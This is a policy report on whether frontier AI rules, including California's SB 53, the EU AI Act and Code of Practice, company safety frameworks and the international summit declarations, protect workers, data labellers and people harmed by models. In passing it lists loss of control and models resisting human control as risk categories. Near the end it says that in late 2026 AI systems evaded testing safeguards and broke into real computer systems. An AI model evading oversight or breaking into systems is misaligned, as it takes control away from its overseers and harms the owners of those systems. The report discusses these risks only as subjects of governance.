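# Workers and individual rights in frontier AI governance frameworks

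## Frontier AI frameworks and the people they affect

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software or operating a computer, while a specialised system handles one. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) places the frontier at or slightly beyond the current cutting edge, so the models that count as frontier change from year to year. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's 2025 law, SB 53, bases its definition on computing power. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The text is available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

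Governments and companies have written many rules for frontier AI models since 2023, and much of the text concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. The same models also affect people at work, in hospitals and in benefit offices. There is disagreement about whether the rules protect these people, and whether rules of this kind should try to.

### Developers and deployers

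A developer builds and supplies a model, and a deployer, such as an employer or a hospital, uses it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and label examples. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process the data for weeks or months. Next, people rate or correct the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. Finally, the developer combines the model with other software to make a product, as OpenAI did when it put GPT-5 inside ChatGPT. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there are few frontier developers and many deployers.

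The division between developers and employers matters because they control different things. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but an employer decides whom to monitor and whom to dismiss. The legislative tracking firm MultiState (2025) pointed out that SB 53 places duties on developers and not on the businesses that use their tools. The statute's use of "deploy" can mislead, because it refers to a developer making a model available to others, not to an employer using it on staff.

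### Four kinds of framework

A frontier AI framework is a law, code of practice, international statement or company policy written for the developers of frontier AI models.

SB 53 is a law, so the state can punish violations. It targets catastrophic risk, defined in the law as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident of certain kinds, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars in property damage.

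A code of practice sets out conduct that companies agree to follow. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, which Bengio and colleagues class as non-binding. Signatories undertake to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. International statements commit governments in general terms. In the best known, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments stressed safety risks from frontier AI and also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

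Company policies are the most common type of framework, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Narayanan and colleagues found that OpenAI's October 2023 policy assigned governance to the company's own teams, a joint board with Microsoft and outside testers. They compared it with *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a proposal that three American advocacy groups had published that August. The proposal called for federal agencies to enforce existing anti-discrimination law, and for companies to tell users when AI is in use and give them an easy way to complain. The comparison is loose because the proposal was not limited to frontier models. Both texts concern the conduct of AI companies, but only the advocacy groups' proposal provides for complaints from users.

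Some frameworks combine company policy with law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk. Each company chooses much of its policy's content, and the state holds the company to it. The statute uses "frontier AI framework" only for this company document, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning.

### The workers

Some people lose work to AI models. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study that Bengio and colleagues cite. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, but other research found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most open to automation. Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank have reversed AI-driven job cuts, according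 to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* (2026). The restored jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost them.

Others keep their jobs but come under algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, monitor, rate or dismiss workers. Durbin (2026) reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* that the chain has been testing headsets that run on OpenAI's technology in 500 American restaurants. A voice named Patty answers questions about recipes and warns managers when the drink machine runs low. The system can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. Burger King describes it as a coaching tool and denies that it is for scoring individuals. The data could be used either way, and the deployer decides which.

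Data labellers often work for a contractor in another country. In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told Swedish journalists that they had watched intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses, including people having sex and using the toilet. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama. Caleb Sama (2026), in *Sama to Lay Off 1,100 Workers in Kenya After Meta Contract Ends*, puts the layoffs at 1,108. Sama issued the notices on 16 April under the redundancy section of Kenya's Employment Act, and workers had six days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. In a BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dispute Over Fate of Kenyan Workers*, Meta said it ended the contract because Sama had failed to meet its standards. Sama rejected the criticism, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleged that Meta was reacting to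 the staff's disclosures. The timing is consistent with that allegation but does not prove it.

Staff at the AI laboratories may see a danger before anyone outside does, but they depend on the company for their living. OpenAI's 2023 policy gave its Superalignment team, since disbanded, the task of keeping very capable systems in line with human intentions. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who tell a regulator or their employer about a breach of the law, or about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). An engineer's warning about a biological weapon would clearly qualify, but it is less clear that a Kenyan labeller's complaint about the footage on their screen would.

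### Applicants, patients, claimants and users

AI affects many people who have no employment relationship with anyone involved. For example, strangers in Nairobi watched users of Meta's glasses undress. A class action and investigations by British and Kenyan regulators followed, according to The Next Web.

Patients may never use the diagnostic system that harms them. Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024), writing for a policy network hosted by the UN's Internet Governance Forum, ask who should pay when such a system produces skewed results and harms patients. The data supplier, the model developer and the hospital all contributed to the outcome, and it is hard to find the flaw that caused the harm. A job applicant whose CV a screening tool discards, or a benefit claimant whose payments stop because a model has flagged the file as suspicious, may receive a form letter and never learn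 that software was involved.

### Rights and duties

A right is a claim that a person (the rights-holder) has on a state or company (the duty-bearer), which must honour it. Treating a harm as a rights matter therefore means asking who owed what to whom, and how the injured person can obtain a remedy. Risk-based regulation instead considers how likely and how severe a harm is, usually added up over a population. This approach gives a lot of weight to a small chance of a great many deaths and very little to one applicant's unfair rejection, even though the rejection may clearly breach that applicant's rights.

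An early statement of the rights approach to AI is the Toronto Declaration of 2018, which deals mainly with discrimination by machine learning systems. Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now prepared it, and Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation had endorsed it by its launch, according to Access Now's *The Toronto Declaration* (2018). The declaration follows international law in defining discrimination as a distinction on grounds such as race, sex, religion or social origin that has the purpose or the effect of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Including effects matters for machine learning because a hiring model that learns from a company's past choices can shut out women without anyone intending it.

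The Toronto Declaration places the primary duty on states, which must avoid discriminatory systems themselves, regulate private use, and guarantee a remedy to anyone whose rights a system violates. Companies have a separate responsibility to respect rights, which they meet through continuing human rights due diligence. They identify who might suffer discrimination, act to prevent it and track the results, and publish what they found and did. If the risk is too high or impossible to reduce, they should not use the system in that setting. An effective remedy can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm will not recur. The Declaration acknowledges a problem that persists today. People cannot challenge a decision if they do not know how a system reached it, and sometimes the organisation using the system cannot explain it either.

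Privacy, equal treatment and remedy are individual rights because one person can invoke them alone, while the rights to organise and bargain are collective. Workers exercise these together, and any agreement they win covers the whole group, including members who would never have gone to court. In May 2023, over 150 people who screened content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI set up a moderators' union in Kenya, the first of its kind in Africa, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*. But a union needs an employer to bargain with, and in the lawsuit Meta's lawyers argued that the moderators were not Meta's employees and that the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company. Outsourcing makes it less clear who is responsible for upholding workers' rights, which hurts both individual and collective claims. Patients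 and job applicants face a more basic obstacle to acting together, since they seldom know who else the same model has rejected.

### Three levels of representation

A framework can name workers or rights as a concern, give people a claim they can enforce, or give them a role in making or applying the rules. The invented clauses below show the difference.

| Level | Invented clause | If the company ignores it |
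|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Developers should consider the effects of their models on workers and fundamental rights." | A worker can complain, but nobody has to respond. |
| Entitlement | "A worker dismissed on the basis of an AI system's output may demand written reasons and a review by a person, and may appeal to the labour tribunal." | The worker can take the case to the tribunal. |
| Part in decisions | "An employer may not use an AI system to monitor staff without the written agreement of their elected representatives." | The representatives can withhold agreement, and the employer may not go ahead. |

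A document's wording alone does not determine how much protection it gives people. The Toronto Declaration mentions employment as one of the opportunities that automated systems can limit, and its passages on remedy read like entitlements. It also lists giving affected groups "decision-making power" in the design, testing and review of public systems as a step states can take, whereas companies need only consult them. But two advocacy groups wrote the declaration, and nobody can sue under it. Any enforceable claims come from the treaties and national laws it relies on.

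Consultation falls between the second and third levels. If an employer must hear its staff but can then do as it likes, the staff have a right to be heard but only a weak role in the decision. The third level is also not always more valuable than the second. For example, a right of appeal is much more useful to a rejected applicant than a seat on a workplace committee.

### Three positions, and how the argument developed

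People who want narrow frontier rules would limit them to catastrophic risk, because a handful of developers can do something about it and other laws already cover employment, privacy and discrimination. SB 53 is close to their model. In its legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "light-touch" and narrower than its predecessor.

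Advocates of basing frameworks on human rights want every framework to start from the person a system may harm, name a duty-bearer, and provide a remedy. They believe a severe violation of one person's rights requires a response even if it never amounts to a catastrophe.

Supporters of the labour position argue that individual claims come too late and cost too much for most workers, who need unions and bargaining power over how employers introduce AI. They extend this argument to the labellers and moderators whom Fairwork, a research project that audits working conditions in AI supply chains, calls the "hidden workforce".

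The argument over rights in AI predates the frontier debate. Amnesty International and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration on 16 May 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, with policing, welfare and health care in mind. Frontier models became a separate subject in 2023, when governments met at Bletchley Park and unions and civil society groups protested their exclusion. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, then convened an expert group and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois followed in July 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

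Bengio and colleagues narrowed their international review in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier. They dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept the effects on jobs. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) found that some US state legislators were working on frontier bills and others on bills about companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. Job applicants seeking protection may have to look to the second group of bills.

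## What the rules for frontier AI developers say about workers and rights

Unlike California's SB 53, the European Union's AI Act names fundamental rights in its definition of the risks that frontier developers must manage. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reprints this definition of "systemic risk" from Article 3(65) of the Act. A systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on a model.

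Suppose a language model marks down CVs from older applicants. The harm stays local if only one employer uses the model, but if hundreds of recruitment products run on it, the bias spreads through the chain as the definition describes and affects a fundamental right, equal treatment. Much weaker models can do the same, though, so it is doubtful that the risk is "specific" to the most advanced ones. Most of the later dispute over the code of practice was about that requirement.

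### Rights and duties in the AI Act

The Act refers to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects privacy and equal treatment as well as workers' rights to information and consultation, collective bargaining, fair working conditions and protection against unjustified dismissal. A developer could therefore reasonably treat mass dismissals by faulty scoring software as a risk to fundamental rights. Job loss from automation is harder to include, because the Charter does not entitle anyone to keep a job that a machine can do. The Act's examples of systemic risk, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, include major accidents, discriminatory content and harm to "public and economic security", but not unemployment.

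The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate models trained with fewer operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrections and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). So far the Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers if those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under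 AI Act*.

These rules give little direct help to a person harmed by a model. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, and Article 89 gives businesses that build on a model a separate right to complain about its developer. A rejected applicant can alert the authorities, but cannot use the rules for general-purpose models to demand an explanation or compensation from the developer. On the three-level test, rights are mentioned prominently and backed by large fines, but the developer is accountable to a regulator rather than to the people whose rights are affected.

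### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code for the Commission in four versions between November 2024 and July 2025.

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Developers could add others, such as privacy violations or threats to economic stability. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, argued that the list favoured severe harms of unclear likelihood over harms to rights that were already in evidence. It also doubted that models at the time added much to the danger of cyberattacks. That doubt is much less convincing now that models have become far better at finding and exploiting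 software flaws, but CDT's argument about rights does not depend on it.

The second draft of the Code kept "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. Its example was models in "high-stakes automated decision systems", which would cover much of the hiring software that now runs on general-purpose models. Developers would also have had to define what level of each systemic risk they considered unacceptable. These provisions were the closest the Code came to a binding duty on frontier developers to deal with bias at work. The draft put privacy, surveillance, sexual images made without consent and economic stability on a secondary list for consideration.

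The third draft, published in March 2025, moved discrimination from the mandatory list to a list of optional risks, alongside privacy. That left cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control on the mandatory list. The shorter list did not satisfy everyone in the industry either. In its *EU AI Act* comments, Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, regarded cyberattacks as by far the most concrete of the four risks and feared that the list would shut out smaller developers.

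The drafters said they made the change because they read the definition as covering only risks that result from high-impact capabilities, and because they considered the remaining risks "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) contested both reasons.

On capabilities, CDT cited research finding that larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. This is good evidence that a rights risk can grow with a model's abilities, but weaker evidence that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since the smaller ones were also prejudiced.

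CDT's answer on other laws was stronger. Most of the AI Act's rights protections apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's model must manage the risks it can reduce through its own design. It usually cannot retrain the model, and under the third draft it would have received little information about the model's training data. The EU's Digital Services Act requires rights assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires none. The AI Act requires fundamental rights impact assessments mainly from public bodies and some private services. If a bias originates in the model, these laws may therefore require no one to correct it there.

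### The objections of March 2025

The politicians who had negotiated the Act protested within weeks. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, told the Commission's vice-president that addressing rights risks had become "entirely voluntary", which they had never intended. The eight signatories included Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states, and members of the European Parliament from the centre-right, liberal, socialist and green groups. Fortune (2025) reported that American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying against parts of the Act and that the lawmakers worried the Commission wanted to please the Trump administration.

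Their letter's legal argument has a weak point. Benifei and the other negotiators quoted the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights and argued that systemic risks need no further narrowing, but they did not address the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The drafters took that condition from the definition. Still, Recital 110 supports the negotiators, because it gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk. If the capability condition excludes nearly all discrimination, it is hard to see why the legislators included those examples.

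In a second letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025), sixteen organisations and individuals pointed out that external assessors would examine only the risks that a developer had itself identified. A developer that left out discrimination would therefore also avoid an independent check on it. CAIDP, a policy centre that took part in three of the drafting groups, complained that the draft had moved away from the Act's spirit on both rights and transparency.

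Neither letter mentions employment. Of the sixteen signatories, only the European Writers' Council represented an occupation, and no trade union confederation signed. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) had already given drafters material for a wider list, including large effects on the labour market and labour exploitation under economic risks. The rights groups were defending a place on the list that discrimination had held in two drafts and job loss had never held.

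### What the final Code requires

The final Code of July 2025 was a partial retreat from the third draft. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out two ways a risk can become a developer's responsibility.

Every signatory must automatically treat four risks as systemic: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable levels of danger and show that its model stays within acceptable limits. Manipulation has some connection with rights because, as the drafters noted, targeted persuasion could exploit people's protected characteristics. The drafters did not put discrimination in hiring back on this list.

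The other route depends on the developer's judgement. The developer must list possible risks under five headings, one of which is fundamental rights. The examples under the headings include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and economic security. The developer then examines each risk's nature and sources and decides whether the risk is systemic. A systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the developer concludes that biased hiring meets the conditions, it takes on the full set of duties, including a duty not to release the model while the risk is unacceptable. Otherwise, it only has to describe its process in a report to the AI Office.

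Developers now have to examine rights risks, which the third draft did not require. But they have a reason to examine them only briefly, because each additional systemic risk they identify brings more testing, more documentation and another possible ground for delaying a release. The main check is the AI Office, which receives the report and can question an implausible omission.

The Code is firmer about rights in its rules on incident reports. A signatory must tell the AI Office within 15 days if its model has directly or indirectly led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The time limit is ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The report must identify the victim or affected group and describe the company's response. If a model used across Europe's recruitment software were found to reject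 pregnant applicants unlawfully, the Code would require its developer to tell the AI Office, but not the applicants, even if the developer had never classed discrimination as a systemic risk.

Copyright holders did better, because the second draft's copyright section required companies to name a point of contact and handle complaints from rightsholders, and the final copyright chapter kept this mechanism. A novelist who believes that a developer ignored the limits on using her books can write to the company and expect it to deal with her complaint, while a translator who has lost her clients to the same model has no equivalent contact. The novelist would still need copyright law, not the Code, to get any money.

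The Code binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

### Affected people and laboratory staff under the Code

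Under the rules, companies should cooperate with people likely to be affected by a model and engage "expert or lay representatives of civil society", but the specific measures make this optional. A developer gathering information on a risk may use surveys, community consultations or interviews with lay people, or it may instead use literature reviews and web searches. Dialogue with affected groups appears in a similar list of methods for monitoring a model after release. Neither list names workers or unions. The glossary briefly mentions the people who label data, as a possible source of bias in test results. The rules do not address their pay or conditions.

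The Code keeps decisions about systemic risk inside the company, dividing responsibility among its board, executives, operational teams and auditors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the Code published in October, contains a detailed checklist for allocating four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. This may well improve risk management, but it does not give anyone outside those groups a role in the decisions.

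The Code's whistleblower protection covers "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe. This could include a contractor's data labeller as well as an employed engineer. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and a hostile work environment. The clause's weakness is that the Code lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, alongside staff surveys and clear messages from management, so a company can argue that it has met the measure in other ways.

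Staff have stronger protection under the Act. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive requires member states to protect people who work for contractors and suppliers as well as direct employees. The chairs of the drafting group still saw gaps and asked the AI Office to open its own channel for anonymous reports, which it did in November 2025. An engineer in Paris can enforce the directive's protections in court, but it is much less certain that a data labeller in Nairobi could use them against a local employer.

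### Changes to the Act in 2026

The drafters had justified the Code's narrow list partly by pointing to the Act's rules for AI systems. In 2026 the EU postponed some of those rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Mayer Brown (2026) described as an attempt to simplify the Act and reduce overlaps with other regulation. The duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's *AI Act* overview includes CV-sorting software among these systems. A ban on emotion recognition in workplaces already applies.

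The delay weakens the case for leaving discrimination to other parts of the Act, at least until the end of 2027. In the meantime, the AI Office can fine a developer over its handling of weapons risks, but the main duties on makers of hiring software will not yet apply.

The Omnibus also shows that legislators can choose to deal with a rights risk directly. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Both had been among the optional risks in the third draft, but lawmakers acted without waiting for developers to decide whether the harm was specific to frontier capabilities.

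### California, New York and Illinois

American state laws use a narrower idea of harm. SB 53 sets a threshold for casualties and property damage in a single incident, and it also limits the kinds of incident that count. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

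A model that replaced 50,000 call-centre workers would meet none of the criteria in this definition. The workers would lose wages, not property, and their losses would result from many employers' decisions over months or years. A model that led thousands of employers to reject disabled applicants would also fall outside the definition. In the same session, California's legislators passed SB 7, a bill on employers' automated decisions, but Governor Newsom vetoed it two weeks after signing SB 53.

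California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, and the law gives most people no claim of their own.

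The statute's whistleblower clause protects "covered employees", defined as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer retaliates against a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue, seek an injunction and recover legal fees if they win. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

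The definition leaves out most of the people who work on a frontier model. An engineer in the advertising team who comes across alarming test results is not a covered employee, although California's general whistleblower law still protects workers who report a breach of the law. The clause also excludes contractors. The earlier SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers involved in assessing critical risks. The Kenyan labeller would not be covered in California, because the developer does not employ the labeller and labelling is not a risk-management job.

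SB 53 reserves three of the fourteen seats on a consortium for representatives of labour organisations. The consortium is to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. Three more members are to come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium can influence who gets access to public computing power and for what purposes, but it has no authority over whether a private developer releases a model. The whole scheme depends on the legislature funding it.

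New York's RAISE Act follows the same general approach. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The 2025 bill had no whistleblower clause for AI staff, but New York's general labour law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Contractors at AI laboratories may therefore be better protected under that law than under California's frontier AI law.

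Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first such mandate in any state. Auditors could catch a company that neglects its published promises, but they can only check the duties a developer has. An audit of precautions against catastrophe will not reveal much about hiring bias or job losses.

### Federal orders and bills

The federal government once addressed frontier models and workers in the same document, President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. It also directed the Labor Department to consult unions and workers in writing principles for employers on job displacement, working conditions and the collection of data about staff. The department also had to issue guidance to ensure that employers who tracked staff with software still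 paid them for all the hours they worked.

The consultation concerned guidance that employers could ignore. Like most executive orders, the order stated that it created no legal rights enforceable against the government. Existing wage law could support a claim for unpaid hours, but the order added no new claim. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) connects the revocation with a wider policy of removing regulatory barriers. The revocation ended both the reporting duty for developers and the federal programme for workers, which shows that a mention in an executive order gives workers little protection, because the next president can revoke it.

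In March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress to regulate AI lightly and to limit states' power to pass their own AI laws. It proposed job training and research into how AI changes work, but no new rights for workers against their employers.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress became public in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main frontier bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The new wording could matter to laboratory staff because a broad federal override might remove the whistleblower clause in SB 53, a state law.

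Members of Congress have put the provisions that would help workers most into separate bills. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees and offer remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI. Unions and researchers would have better figures to support their arguments, but dismissed workers would not gain any claim against their employers.

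### Company safety frameworks

*Civil society's urgent warning* reviewed the companies' own policies in March 2025, because the Code's drafters had used those policies as a model. It found only one that seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Many, including Google's and Meta's, left out bias and discrimination.

Later versions covered similar kinds of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mass unemployment could easily cost that much, but OpenAI tracks no corresponding capability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that resist human control. Neither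 company made job loss or discrimination a reason to hold back a release.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 focused on weapons and automated AI research, but it also made two promises to the company's staff. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. An employee might be able to rely on the second promise in a contract dispute. Neither promise covers people whose work is directed by the model.

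These policies are narrow, but a developer can test for bias or restrict the use of its model in hiring under other policies. SB 53's duty to publish and follow a policy does not cover policies on bias, so a company can quietly drop a commitment on discrimination without violating California's frontier AI law.

| Framework | Mention | Entitlement | Part in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fundamental rights, but not jobs | Protection for whistleblowers; no claim against a developer for people a model harms | None for workers |
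| EU Code of Practice | Rights as a type of risk that developers must consider | Complaints to the company for copyright holders | Consultation of affected people, if the developer chooses |
| California's SB 53 | Neither rights nor jobs in the definition of catastrophic risk | Right to sue over retaliation, for staff who manage critical safety risks | Three labour seats on the CalCompute consortium |
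| 2023 executive order, revoked in 2025 | Job displacement, monitoring and pay | None | Consultation of unions on guidance for employers |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks of 2025 | Neither job loss nor discrimination | None for people outside the company | None for workers |

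## What international agreements say, and how often AI rules mention labour

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the first international statement on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments have since held three more AI summits, agreed a digital compact at the United Nations and opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. Only the treaty can bind states. A government faces no fine for ignoring a summit declaration, and a dismissed worker cannot rely on one in court. At most, officials can recognise workers as a concern in these non-binding texts or include them in the drafting.

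Non-binding texts can still shape later law. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to write the kind of safety policies that sixteen AI companies jointly promised at the Seoul summit in 2024.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* mentions employment once, between housing and transport, in a list of areas of daily life where AI is already used. It contains no commitment on jobs or working conditions. After a passage on human rights and fairness, it discusses frontier models, which the signatories said could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology.

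The UK Government (2023) announced signatories that included China and the United States. The second day's meeting was smaller. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI businesses, from Amazon Web Services to xAI, as parties to a statement on how governments and developers should work together. The list includes neither China nor any union. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described the first day's discussion as "broad and inclusive", although unions and civil society groups had protested against their exclusion.

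In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU again referred to human rights and privacy. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made commitments that had more practical effect. Each promised to define the level of severe risk at which it would not develop or release a model, and to publish a policy for staying below that level. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as civil society groups and the public took part in assessing the risks, which a company can do by stating that no outsider took part.

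Work became a priority in its own right at the Paris summit of February 2025. About sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed a statement that called for AI that "positively shapes the future of work and labour markets". They proposed a network of observatories to study the effects on jobs and referred to social dialogue, the International Labour Organization's term for negotiation and consultation among governments, employers and workers. Unions could use the observatories' research in bargaining, but the statement gave them no new right to bargain. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Britain objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security.

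Both countries joined the more than eighty governments and international organisations that endorsed the declaration of the Delhi summit in February 2026. Its passages on work dealt mainly with skills and pointed to voluntary principles on retraining, which do not oblige employers to pay for courses. Several AI companies separately promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their models, to help governments make policy on jobs. This data could be very useful to economists, but it would not help workers whose employers have just replaced them with a model.

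The AI summits paid more attention to work as their focus moved away from frontier models. Bletchley and Seoul concentrated on the most capable systems and barely discussed employment. Paris and Delhi dealt with AI in general, including jobs, energy use and poorer countries' access to computing power. Neither of the later summits produced a commitment on jobs as specific as the one companies made on severe risks in Seoul, though supporters of narrow frontier rules could see it as sensible to handle the two subjects separately.

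### The frontier statements of late 2026

Governments turned their attention back to frontier models in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission's president signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

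The text does not mention workers or human rights. It does require that AI be developed and used "in line with international law", which includes human rights treaties and, for the states that have ratified them, the ILO's labour conventions. But none of its specific requests applies that principle to a person's rights. When the signatories raised fairness, they meant fairness between countries in access to expertise and to the benefits of AI. Kenya's president, William Ruto, was one of the signatories. Data labellers and moderators in Nairobi work for suppliers of the companies the leaders were addressing, but the leaders made no requests of those companies about suppliers' working conditions.

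Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron convened talks in Paris that led to a longer text. Around 50 people took part in person or online, including heads of government, researchers and leaders of the main laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI but not Google or Meta.

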